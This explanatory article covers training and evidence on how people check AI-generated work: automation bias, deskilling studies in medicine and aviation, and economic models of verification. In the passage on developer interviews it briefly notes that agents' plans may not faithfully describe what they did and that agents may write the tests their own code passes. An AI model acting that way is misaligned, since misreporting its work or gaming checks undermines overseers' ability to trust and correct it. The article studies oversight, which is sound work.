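# Simulated practice for people who review automated output

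## What reviewing automated output requires and how people learned it

In simulated practice, reviewers examine work that a machine has produced, decide whether it is correct, and then learn whether they were right. The trainers know where the errors are, usually because they planted them. Aviation and nuclear power have long used simulators to rehearse rare failures. Interest in similar training for office work and programming is more recent and follows the spread of generative AI, software that writes text and code on request. Employees who use this software spend part of their time checking its output. It also does some of the junior tasks through which earlier employees learned to check work. It is uncertain whether practice on known errors can make up for that lost experience, and few studies have tested this directly.

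Reviewers of automated drafts have to catch errors like those in a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell filed in April 2026. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. The opposing firm found the errors. Suppose a first-year associate has to check a similar draft before it goes to court. The draft reads well and has one serious fault. Its main argument rests on a case that is real and correctly cited, but the court in that case decided something else.

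### The steps of a review

A long motion contains hundreds of statements, and the associate has time to verify only some of them. Style used to help the associate choose which ones, since a clumsy passage often meant a careless author. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers relied on polish and length as signs of effort, and that neither now separates good work from bad. The essay is a proposal and reports no measurements. Its reasoning also applies to legal drafts, so the associate has to choose statements by how much depends on them, starting with those the argument needs.

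The next step is to find independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come from the system that wrote the draft. The associate does this by opening the judgment itself. Reviewers easily neglect this step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee software agents, which are programs that plan and write code with little supervision. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although an agent may have written the tests too. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake. The findings rest on what the developers said they did at work, and twelve of them worked for one company. The interviews do not show how many faults these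 habits let through.

After opening the judgment, the associate still has to recognise the fault, which takes enough legal knowledge to distinguish what the court decided from what it merely remarked on. Runyon (2026), in *The missing skill in legal AI training*, interviews Lucie Allen, co-chief executive of the legal training company Barbri, who recommends a checklist for confirming that a traceable source exists, that somebody has checked it, and that the lawyer understands what it says. The faulty citation passes the first check and fails only when somebody reads the case and understands it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a cue is available to the person overseeing a system and whether that person can notice it, and lists lack of training among the things that make noticing harder.

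People who know a subject very well can fail at this step too. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a small change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for which a language model wrote all the code and the accompanying description. Sasha Levin, who submitted the change, had reviewed and tested it, and he had written the header file it relied on. The change switched a table in memory to a different programming interface and silently dropped `__read_mostly`, an attribute that marks data programs seldom modify. Levin missed the deletion, and so did the maintainer who accepted the change. In the comments on the article, the maintainer said he had thought that Levin wrote the code and that Levin would not have removed the attribute without mentioning it. He believed he would have caught the mistake if he had known a model wrote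 the code.

Then the reviewer judges how much the fault matters. The kernel fault was minor because the attribute affects only speed, and one commenter thought removing it might be an improvement. It was still a mistake, because nobody had intended the removal. The fault in the associate's draft is far more serious, because it leaves the main argument without support.

Last, the reviewer accepts the work, repairs it or sends it back. Sending it back creates more work for the reviewer. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

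"Verification skill" here means the ability to carry out these steps and so tell correct work from faulty work in a given field. It includes knowing what to check the work against.

### What apprenticeship taught, and what it did badly

Few junior lawyers or programmers took a course in review. They learned it by producing the work themselves. A junior lawyer who drafts motions finds out which parts are easy to get wrong, and therefore where to look for mistakes in somebody else's. One of the developers in the interviews said he could review his own code much faster than another person's, and compared it to reading his own handwriting. Another described her understanding of agent-written code as very surface-level. Producing the work also prepares a person to defend it. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), the kernel developer Al Viro insists that somebody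 must be able to answer active questioning about any change, whatever its origin.

Juniors also learned from having their work corrected. When a senior colleague marked up a draft, the junior saw the fault, the evidence that it was a fault, and the fix together. The amount of practice mattered too. A commenter under Corbet's first article observed that reviewers learn the typical errors through years of debugging their own code and other people's. Watching seniors taught juniors what is hardest to write down, such as which faults a partner lets pass and which ones stop a filing. This evidence is testimony from practitioners. Allen, who says that junior lawyers are losing the repeated practice that builds judgment, also leads a company that plans to sell a simulation tool.

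Apprenticeship had obvious weaknesses as a way of teaching review. Juniors saw cases in whatever order clients and projects supplied them, so one might meet a certain kind of error every month and another not for years. Feedback was slow and uneven. Seniors usually said so when they disagreed with a junior's objection, but when a junior approved faulty work, the fault might surface months later, in front of somebody else, or never. Whether people discover a missed fault can depend on luck. The submitter and maintainer of the kernel change learned of their oversight because a reader of a news article happened to inspect the code.

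Apprentices also learned to recognize the errors that people make. The commenter on debugging added that language models produce errors a well-meaning human would not, such as a professional-looking change that calls functions that do not exist. Another commenter replied that juniors who review a model's output before submitting it might become reviewers sooner. That is possible, but live review only gives juniors cases to practice on, with no reliable way to learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

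### The parts of a practice environment

A simulated practice environment is a setting outside live work that supplies both cases and answers. For the associate it could look like this:

- a task, for example to check a motion before filing, with access to the statute and the judgments;
- machine output, in this case a set of drafts from a language model;
- known errors in some of the drafts, with the remaining drafts verified as sound;
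- the trainee's verdict on each draft, with the location of any fault and the reason for the objection;
- feedback on that verdict, including the evidence that settles it;
- a score over many drafts, which counts false alarms as well as missed errors.

A seeded error is one that trainers plant in otherwise verified work. Trainers can also use errors that a model made, provided that somebody has found and confirmed them. Some drafts must be sound, because if every draft contained an error, a trainee could score perfectly by objecting to everything.

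Two other kinds of training have similar names. Role-play simulators teach conversation skills, for example by having a law student interview a simulated client to practise asking questions and listening. They can be useful without including any documents to accept or reject. General courses in AI literacy explain how models work, why they invent sources and what an employer permits. They may tell people to verify output without giving them repeated practice at judging it. Legal Cheek notes that Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to verify AI-generated material rigorously, and the firm admitted that its policies had not been followed in this instance.

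### Errors that automated aids encourage

Reviewers often use automated checkers, which look for errors and report what they find. Suppose the associate runs the draft through a citation checker, which confirms that every case exists. The associate reads no further and misses a case that the draft misdescribes. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the checker wrongly marked a genuine quotation as false and the associate deleted it, that would be a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice. A machine-written draft is itself a kind of advice, so approving a faulty one on trust is also a commission error.

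Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to miss what the aid fails to flag. One interviewed developer said that he usually had to trust the model when he was working with an unfamiliar software library. Complacency is checking an aid less than the task requires, usually because it has been reliable so far.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The conclusion about practice may be less discouraging for simulated practice, because ordinary practice with a reliable aid contains few failures to learn from, whereas a practice environment can make failures frequent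 and reveal each one. The conclusion about training is broader and harder to set aside, although it predates generative AI, so any claim that practice environments work needs results to support it.

### Measuring how well a reviewer discriminates

A count of errors caught is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer can raise it by objecting more often. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people tell a signal, which for a reviewer is a fault, from background noise. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before responding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this distinction to decisions made with AI.

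The measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0, while larger proportions give positive values and smaller ones give negative values. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the difference between the two z values, d′, as the distance between the average signal and the average noise in standard deviations. The calculation assumes that both follow bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who flags at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore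 a d′ of zero.

Consider two trainees:

| | Errors caught | z | Sound work flagged | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee A | 80% | 0.84 | 40% | −0.25 | about 1.09 |
| Trainee B | 50% | 0 | 5% | −1.64 | about 1.64 |

A catches more errors but is worse at telling them apart from sound work. If B became as ready to object as A and flagged 40% of sound work, the same model predicts that B would catch about 92% of the errors.

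Two reviewers check the same 200 documents, 20 of which are faulty. Reviewer A finds 16 of the faults and raises 72 false alarms, while reviewer B finds 10 and raises 9. An employer for whom a missed error would be a disaster might still prefer A for today's batch. But the two need different training. B mostly has to learn to object on weaker evidence, while A has to learn what a fault looks like.

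### Why review has become a constraint

The need for good reviewers grows with the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. By the end of the study, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

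The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, which the researchers define as those with a human-written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while roughly doubling the number approved without comment.

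These figures describe reviewing behaviour at work, but they don't show how many faults the reviewers missed, because nobody had a list of the faulty changes. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. They also did not assign AI use at random, and a company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is not typical. Still, a doubled load is a reason for concern. A maintainer commenting under Corbet's first article recalled going through some 6,000 kernel changes in a weekend and noticing that he had begun to answer yes or no mechanically because a change looked like an earlier one.

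The effect on learning is less clear than the effect on workload. He and colleagues note that code review passes on knowledge as well as finding defects, so a fall in comments could leave juniors with less correction. But each developer was also producing about twice as many changes. If the company-wide shares hold for the average developer, roughly eight of that developer's changes a month received human comments before the mandate, and about nine did in April 2026. Over the same period, the number without human comments rose from about 13 a month to 35.

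## Evidence on checking skill when machines do the routine work

The developers whom He and colleagues followed ended up approving far more code without comment than before. Nobody measured whether they also became worse at finding faults, but many people who write about AI expect this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strong claim that extended use of AI systems wears down the mental abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper rests on other researchers' findings.

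The argument combines several claims that need separate evidence. Experienced reviewers may lose skill because they no longer practise. Beginners may do their work with AI and never acquire the skill. Employers may also hire fewer beginners, giving fewer people the chance to learn. An experienced reviewer might need only a refresher, while a beginner would need a full course, but no course would make up for a lack of jobs for beginners.

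A fall in detection also doesn't prove that anyone has lost skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes reviewers who miss errors because their competence has deteriorated from those who miss them because they defer to an automated aid, and from experts who miss them because they have not followed the current situation. Only the first group has something to relearn.

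### Loss of existing skill

The closest evidence on skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after. It therefore measured unaided detection in real patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

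The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The adenoma detection rate is the share of all examined patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, so it can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after the clinics introduced AI (odds ratio 0.69). They could not adjust for all differences between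 patients, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to inspect the bowel less thoroughly, which would lower the rate because the software can mark only what the camera shows. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting, which might have helped to decide between these explanations.

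There are other reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, although they are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain the large falls at the best clinics.

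Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation in a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might search each frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole bowel lining or to judge which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as institutions preserve the abilities that people need when the tool fails. To preserve them, they recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The study cannot show whether such a shift happened, and the extra care would benefit a patient examined without AI only if it also found adenomas. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń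 and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

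| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three had lower rates at the end than at the start and three had higher ones. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed no deskilling, but their data do not rule it out. The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

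The trials also differ in ways that could make both results correct. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less watchful rather than less able to recognize an adenoma. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since the software did not improve their detection while it was running. Some doctors disliked its alerts, and people who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

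In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator to study how prolonged use of automation affects the ability to fly by hand. They varied how much of the automation was available. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even those who said they seldom practised. They did worse at cognitive tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared when everything was switched off and pilots had to build a picture of where they were and keep it up to date.

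Reviewing a contract or a code change is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than moving its control column. A review by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which Gan and Gan cite, also found that unused skills decay faster when they are cognitive or depend on accuracy than when they are physical. However, the pilot study was small and relied on pilots' own reports of their practice.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) conducted a larger study of manual flying. According to Gan and Gan, the study covered 126 randomly selected airline pilots, and recent practice predicted performance on a hand-flown precision approach better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. This is consistent with Casner's finding that control skills held up reasonably well, because pilots can all remain competent while those with recent practice perform better. The study was observational, so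 the pilots who had practised recently may have differed in other ways. Aviation regulators nevertheless require some recent practice.

Gan and Gan point out that neither the medical nor the aviation research isolates the cause of weaker unaided performance. Nobody has varied how much practice experienced reviewers get and then tested how well they find errors on their own. The evidence from pilots makes it plausible that skills can decay, but the evidence from colonoscopies leaves this uncertain. Nobody knows how fast a lawyer or programmer would lose the ability to check work.

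### Whether beginners still learn

Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use AI for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the skills that expertise depends on. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. AI assistance affected what they learned, and the effect depended on how they used it. Average AI use in a company is therefore a poor guide to what its juniors are learning. The experiment was about learning to use a library, and Gan and Gan caution against treating it as an estimate of how much skill in a checking task declines over the long term.

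The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are a closer match to junior reviewers, because their job was to detect things. They had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. With the software running, they found polyps in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected part of this gain to last after they removed the software. The rate without AI ended higher than it began, at 36.3%, but mainly because the mix of doctors had changed. The three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did 299 of the 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the improvement remained (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That estimate doesn't adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have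 polyps.

These doctors did better work while using the software but had not improved when they later worked without it. A supervisor who saw only the assisted examinations could easily have concluded that they were learning. A law firm could make the same mistake if it judges a junior by drafts the junior checked with an AI tool.

The trial can't show that AI prevented learning, because it had no group of beginners who worked without AI throughout, and beginners who have already done several hundred examinations may improve slowly anyway. Three of the seven also did too few examinations in the final phase to show whether they had improved. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, any effect of AI can't be separated from the effect of about 17 months of additional experience. If that experience would normally have improved their detection, AI could have done some harm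 even though their detection stayed flat.

Doctors may learn little from the software's marks because they no longer have to search for polyps themselves. Pedersen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was marking polyps. A beginner who waits for the mark still sees many polyps, but gets less practice at noticing one without help. Similarly, an associate who reads only the passages that a citation checker has flagged gets less practice at finding errors without it.

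Some doctors keep learning when they use AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the study continued to improve in examinations they did without AI. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change, which should worry employers because these doctors had the most to learn. The study was not randomised, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The results are still evidence against the idea that routine use of AI stops everybody from learning.

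### Fewer junior jobs

All these people had jobs where they could learn. If employers give AI the tasks they used to hire juniors to do, some people will not get such a job. Economists disagree about whether AI explains the weaker employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have studied that gap as a possible effect of AI, while Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as an explanation. The cause matters for forecasts, because a gap caused by remote work would not necessarily widen as AI improves.

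Employment figures are weak evidence about checking skill, whatever explains them, because they count how many juniors have jobs, not what those juniors do. A firm could hire half as many juniors and train each of them better. Another could hire as many as before but have them approve AI drafts that nobody explains to them, so its employment figures would look healthy while its juniors learned little.

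A shortage of juniors would also take years to become a shortage of reviewers, because today's seniors learned before generative AI existed and employers can ask them to do the checking until they retire. How safe this is depends on how well experience protects people from an AI system's mistakes.

### How far experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews. The radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which they believed was the output of a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this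 often:

| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers were less than three points ahead of the least experienced when the suggestions were correct, but more than 25 points ahead when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A hospital that observed its radiologists only when the software was right would have missed both this vulnerability and nearly all the benefit of experience.

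Sánchez says these figures should not be applied to hospitals, because the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in the systems hospitals use and no patient depended on the answers. The comparison also doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without a suggestion. Although it is good evidence that wrong advice misleads experienced readers, it can't reliably show how often this happens at work.

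Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, with some told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice harmed both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent. A junior who has learned to defer to a partner may therefore also defer to a draft written by an AI system.

In the mammography experiment, the readers made commission errors by following a wrong suggestion. Experienced readers can also make omission errors. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors. But unlike the mammography experiment,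 it compared aided with unaided work, and it suggests that professionals too can be misled when a checker flags nothing.

Experience may also affect how serious a mistake is. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of throat tissue twice, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI helped overall, raising the share of invasive cancers they recognised from 82.7% to 88.8%. But in 19 of the 312 readings of cancer slides with AI, both the pathologist and the model missed the cancer. In five of those, the pathologist had recognised it when working without AI.

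Among the pathologists who made mistakes, the specialists made less harmful ones. One accepted the model's diagnosis of a severe precancerous change, which was wrong but still alarming. Another rejected a reassuring diagnosis from the model and chose the severe precancerous category. Two less experienced pathologists followed the model when it called cancers mild or harmless, even though the display marked its confidence in these predictions as low. With only four people, this pattern can at most suggest that specialists may see that the model's answer cannot be right even when they do not know the correct one.

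None of these studies separates the effect of experience from the effect of who stays in a profession long enough to gain it. They also don't show what kind of experience protects. The very experienced radiologists must have done most of their reading without modern AI. Someone who has spent ten years reading mammograms with AI may be less protected, despite having the same job title.

### Whether reviewers know how well they check

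Reviewers who noticed their own weaknesses could ask for help or extra practice. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) collected some evidence on whether people notice such weaknesses. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT for a problem also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

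On the hardest problem, 47.8% of the answers were correct, but about 82% of participants (34.6 percentage points more) believed they had the right solution. About 68% thought they could prove it was right. Participants were thus less sure they could verify a solution than they were of the solution itself, which suggests some awareness of the difficulty. If the figures are comparable, though, they still underestimated it.

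The percentages may not show overconfidence, because they may describe different groups. Only participants who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about confidence, whereas the researchers scored the answers that participants submitted. With 23 participants, each person also accounts for more than four percentage points. The sample changed between surveys, and the researchers recruited whoever was available and had no comparison group without AI. They measured how well people solved problems, not how well they found faults in finished solutions. A firmer test of overconfidence would compare how sure each reviewer was of each verdict with whether that verdict was right.

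## Economic models of how checking skill is lost and replaced

Maintaining people's ability to check work takes time and money, and an employer may decide that it isn't worth it. Two economic models from 2026 analyze that decision. Both are theoretical, so neither includes measurements of how trainees behaved, how well they found errors in new cases or how they performed at work. The models are useful because they specify the conditions required for simulated practice to replace lost experience.

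### Producing work and checking it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, the cost to automate a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Computing power and knowledge are both growing, so this cost keeps falling.

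The cost to verify depends mainly on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether a piece of work is sound, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, whereas a bad investment may not be recognizable for years, and somebody remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out. An experienced lawyer may see at once that a cited case does not support the argument, while a novice finds out when the other side replies.

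A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker. It checks the result only when checking costs less than it is willing to spend. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of them without checking the results.

### The missing junior loop

Experience comes partly from doing the work that machines are taking over. Catalini and colleagues describe how the stock of experience changes over time with this equation:

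Ṡ = δ Tₑᵞ (Tₘ + σTₛᵢₘ)¹⁻ᵞ − dS

- Ṡ is the rate at which experience, S, grows or shrinks.
- Tₑ is time in formal education.
- Tₘ is time spent on measurable work, the kind that machines can learn to do.
- Tₛᵢₘ is time in simulated practice.
- σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of work.
- γ is the importance of theory relative to hands-on experience, and δ converts time into experience.
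- d is the share of experience that people lose in each period, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity measure d′.

In this model, people gain experience by combining education with work or practice, and they steadily lose some of the experience they have. Because the equation multiplies education by hands-on time, somebody who never works or practises gains no experience, however long they study.

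The "missing junior loop" follows from this. As machines take over junior work, Tₘ falls and people gain less experience. Checking then becomes more expensive, so firms check less, and only more simulated practice can stop the decline.

Most of the paper's formal results come from a simpler version of the equation:

Ṡ = Tₘ + Tₛᵢₘ − dS

This version leaves out σ, so an hour of practice counts for as much as an hour of work. Catalini and colleagues say that this version represents high-fidelity practice, but the assumption greatly affects how much time reviewers have left for checking. Suppose they spend 60% of their time producing work and 40% checking it, and AI then does half of the production. If practice is as good as work, they can maintain their experience by spending the freed 30% of their time on practice. If practice is half as good, they need to spend 60% of their time on it, which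 leaves 10% for checking. If it is a quarter as good, they would need 120% of their time.

Catalini and colleagues give no estimate of σ when they introduce it or when they derive their results. They cite evidence that young workers are losing jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and a study by Beane (2019) in which surgical trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn robotic surgery. Both concern the loss of ordinary experience, and neither shows that simulation can replace it. They refer to the 10,000-hour rule popularised by Malcolm Gladwell for the amount of practice that mastery takes.

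Gan and Gan also write that AI-generated simulations can be far more efficient than learning on the job, and that juniors could compress years of experience into months. Their equation doesn't allow this, since σ cannot be greater than 1. The claim may still be true of some skills. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work. A result for a clinical procedure is also weak evidence of how well simulation teaches people to check contracts.

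Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can bring people up to the current frontier of knowledge but not beyond it, because a machine could learn any task that somebody can simulate perfectly. Practice with seeded errors does not require a perfect simulation. If it did, the tasks that were easiest to practise would be the ones that least needed a human reviewer. Trainers only need to know the answers for the cases they use, and a law partner can know what is wrong with 200 old motions without having built a machine that can check the next one.

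Catalini and colleagues hold the reviewer's wage fixed when they prove that practice makes checking cheaper. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider wages that rise faster than experience, in which case a more experienced reviewer costs more per check. Training many reviewers might keep their wages down, but the core model cannot show whether it would because it takes wages as given.

### Criticism of the paper

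In *Import AI 447*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the paper fun but asked whether it was "theory slop". He thought that parts of it read like AI-generated text and that the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument, but added that there was no real way to know. The paper acknowledges help from four AI systems with the manuscript. Clark still took seriously its main warning that societies need to invest in checking what AI does.

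Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that experience comes from work and practice, and that people do less of the work as machines improve. Experience then has to fall unless practice increases, so the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The equations help keep track of this argument, but they can't show how large the problem is or whether practice would solve it.

The blog post *Theory Slop* contains a longer critique, although its writer relied heavily on AI systems for the analysis. The writer complains that the paper makes sweeping claims about AI and human cognition without citing research on either. The writer also argues that AI capable of everything the paper expects should not need people to check its work, which would remove the bottleneck the model depends on.

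The most relevant criticism in *Theory Slop* is that work teaches juniors professional norms, judgment under uncertainty and what it is like to be accountable for a mistake, as well as how to do a task. Simulated practice could help with judgment, because it can show trainees how often they were wrong when they felt sure. It is less likely to teach accountability, because trainees don't face a court sanction for approving a faulty practice draft. The value of σ could therefore be high for one part of a reviewer's job and close to zero for another, and a single value for the whole job would not show this difference.

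Catalini and colleagues describe their extensions of the core model as sketches and promise a full formal treatment in an updated version. Even then, finding out how well simulated practice replaces work would require comparing people who learned in each way.

### How a better checker can leave people less skilled

In the missing junior loop, skill declines because machines do the work that used to build it. Gan and Gan show that an organisation might also choose to let skill decline, even if it bears all the harm from its mistakes and correctly foresees the loss of skill.

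Gan and Gan's model combines evidence from the reviewer and an automated checker. If the two are independent, the squares of their d′ values add. Gan and Gan therefore measure skill by how much training adds to a reviewer's squared d′, above the 0.25 an untrained person would have. The combined evidence then determines what share of errors the organisation detects, given that it wrongly flags 5% of sound work.

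The formula shows why skill becomes less valuable as the checker improves. Suppose training raises reviewers' skill from 2 to 3. Without a checker, the share of errors detected would rise from about 44% to 56%. With the weakest checker in the model, it would rise from about 68% to 76%. With the strongest, it would rise only from 99.6% to 99.7%, so an organisation with this checker gains almost nothing from the extra training until the checker fails.

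Gan and Gan then simulate organisations that choose how much practice and training to pay for. Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless they renew it, and the checker is unavailable for 20% of the time overall. The figures below come from simulations using parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from measurements of real checkers or reviewers.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
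|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Each row starts after the checker has worked for a long time. Moving from the weakest to the strongest checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. At that point, reviewers who had the strongest checker are not much better than people untrained for the task, who would detect about 13%.

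In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strongest checker has stopped paying for routine practice and keeps only a little dedicated training. It drops practice before training because Gan and Gan assume that the first units of training are cheaper. Like Catalini, Hui and Wu, they therefore assume that training can build the skill.

The strongest checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long simulated history, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. When the checker fails, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. The averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A software update that both disabled the checker and introduced new errors would make the lack of skill more harmful.

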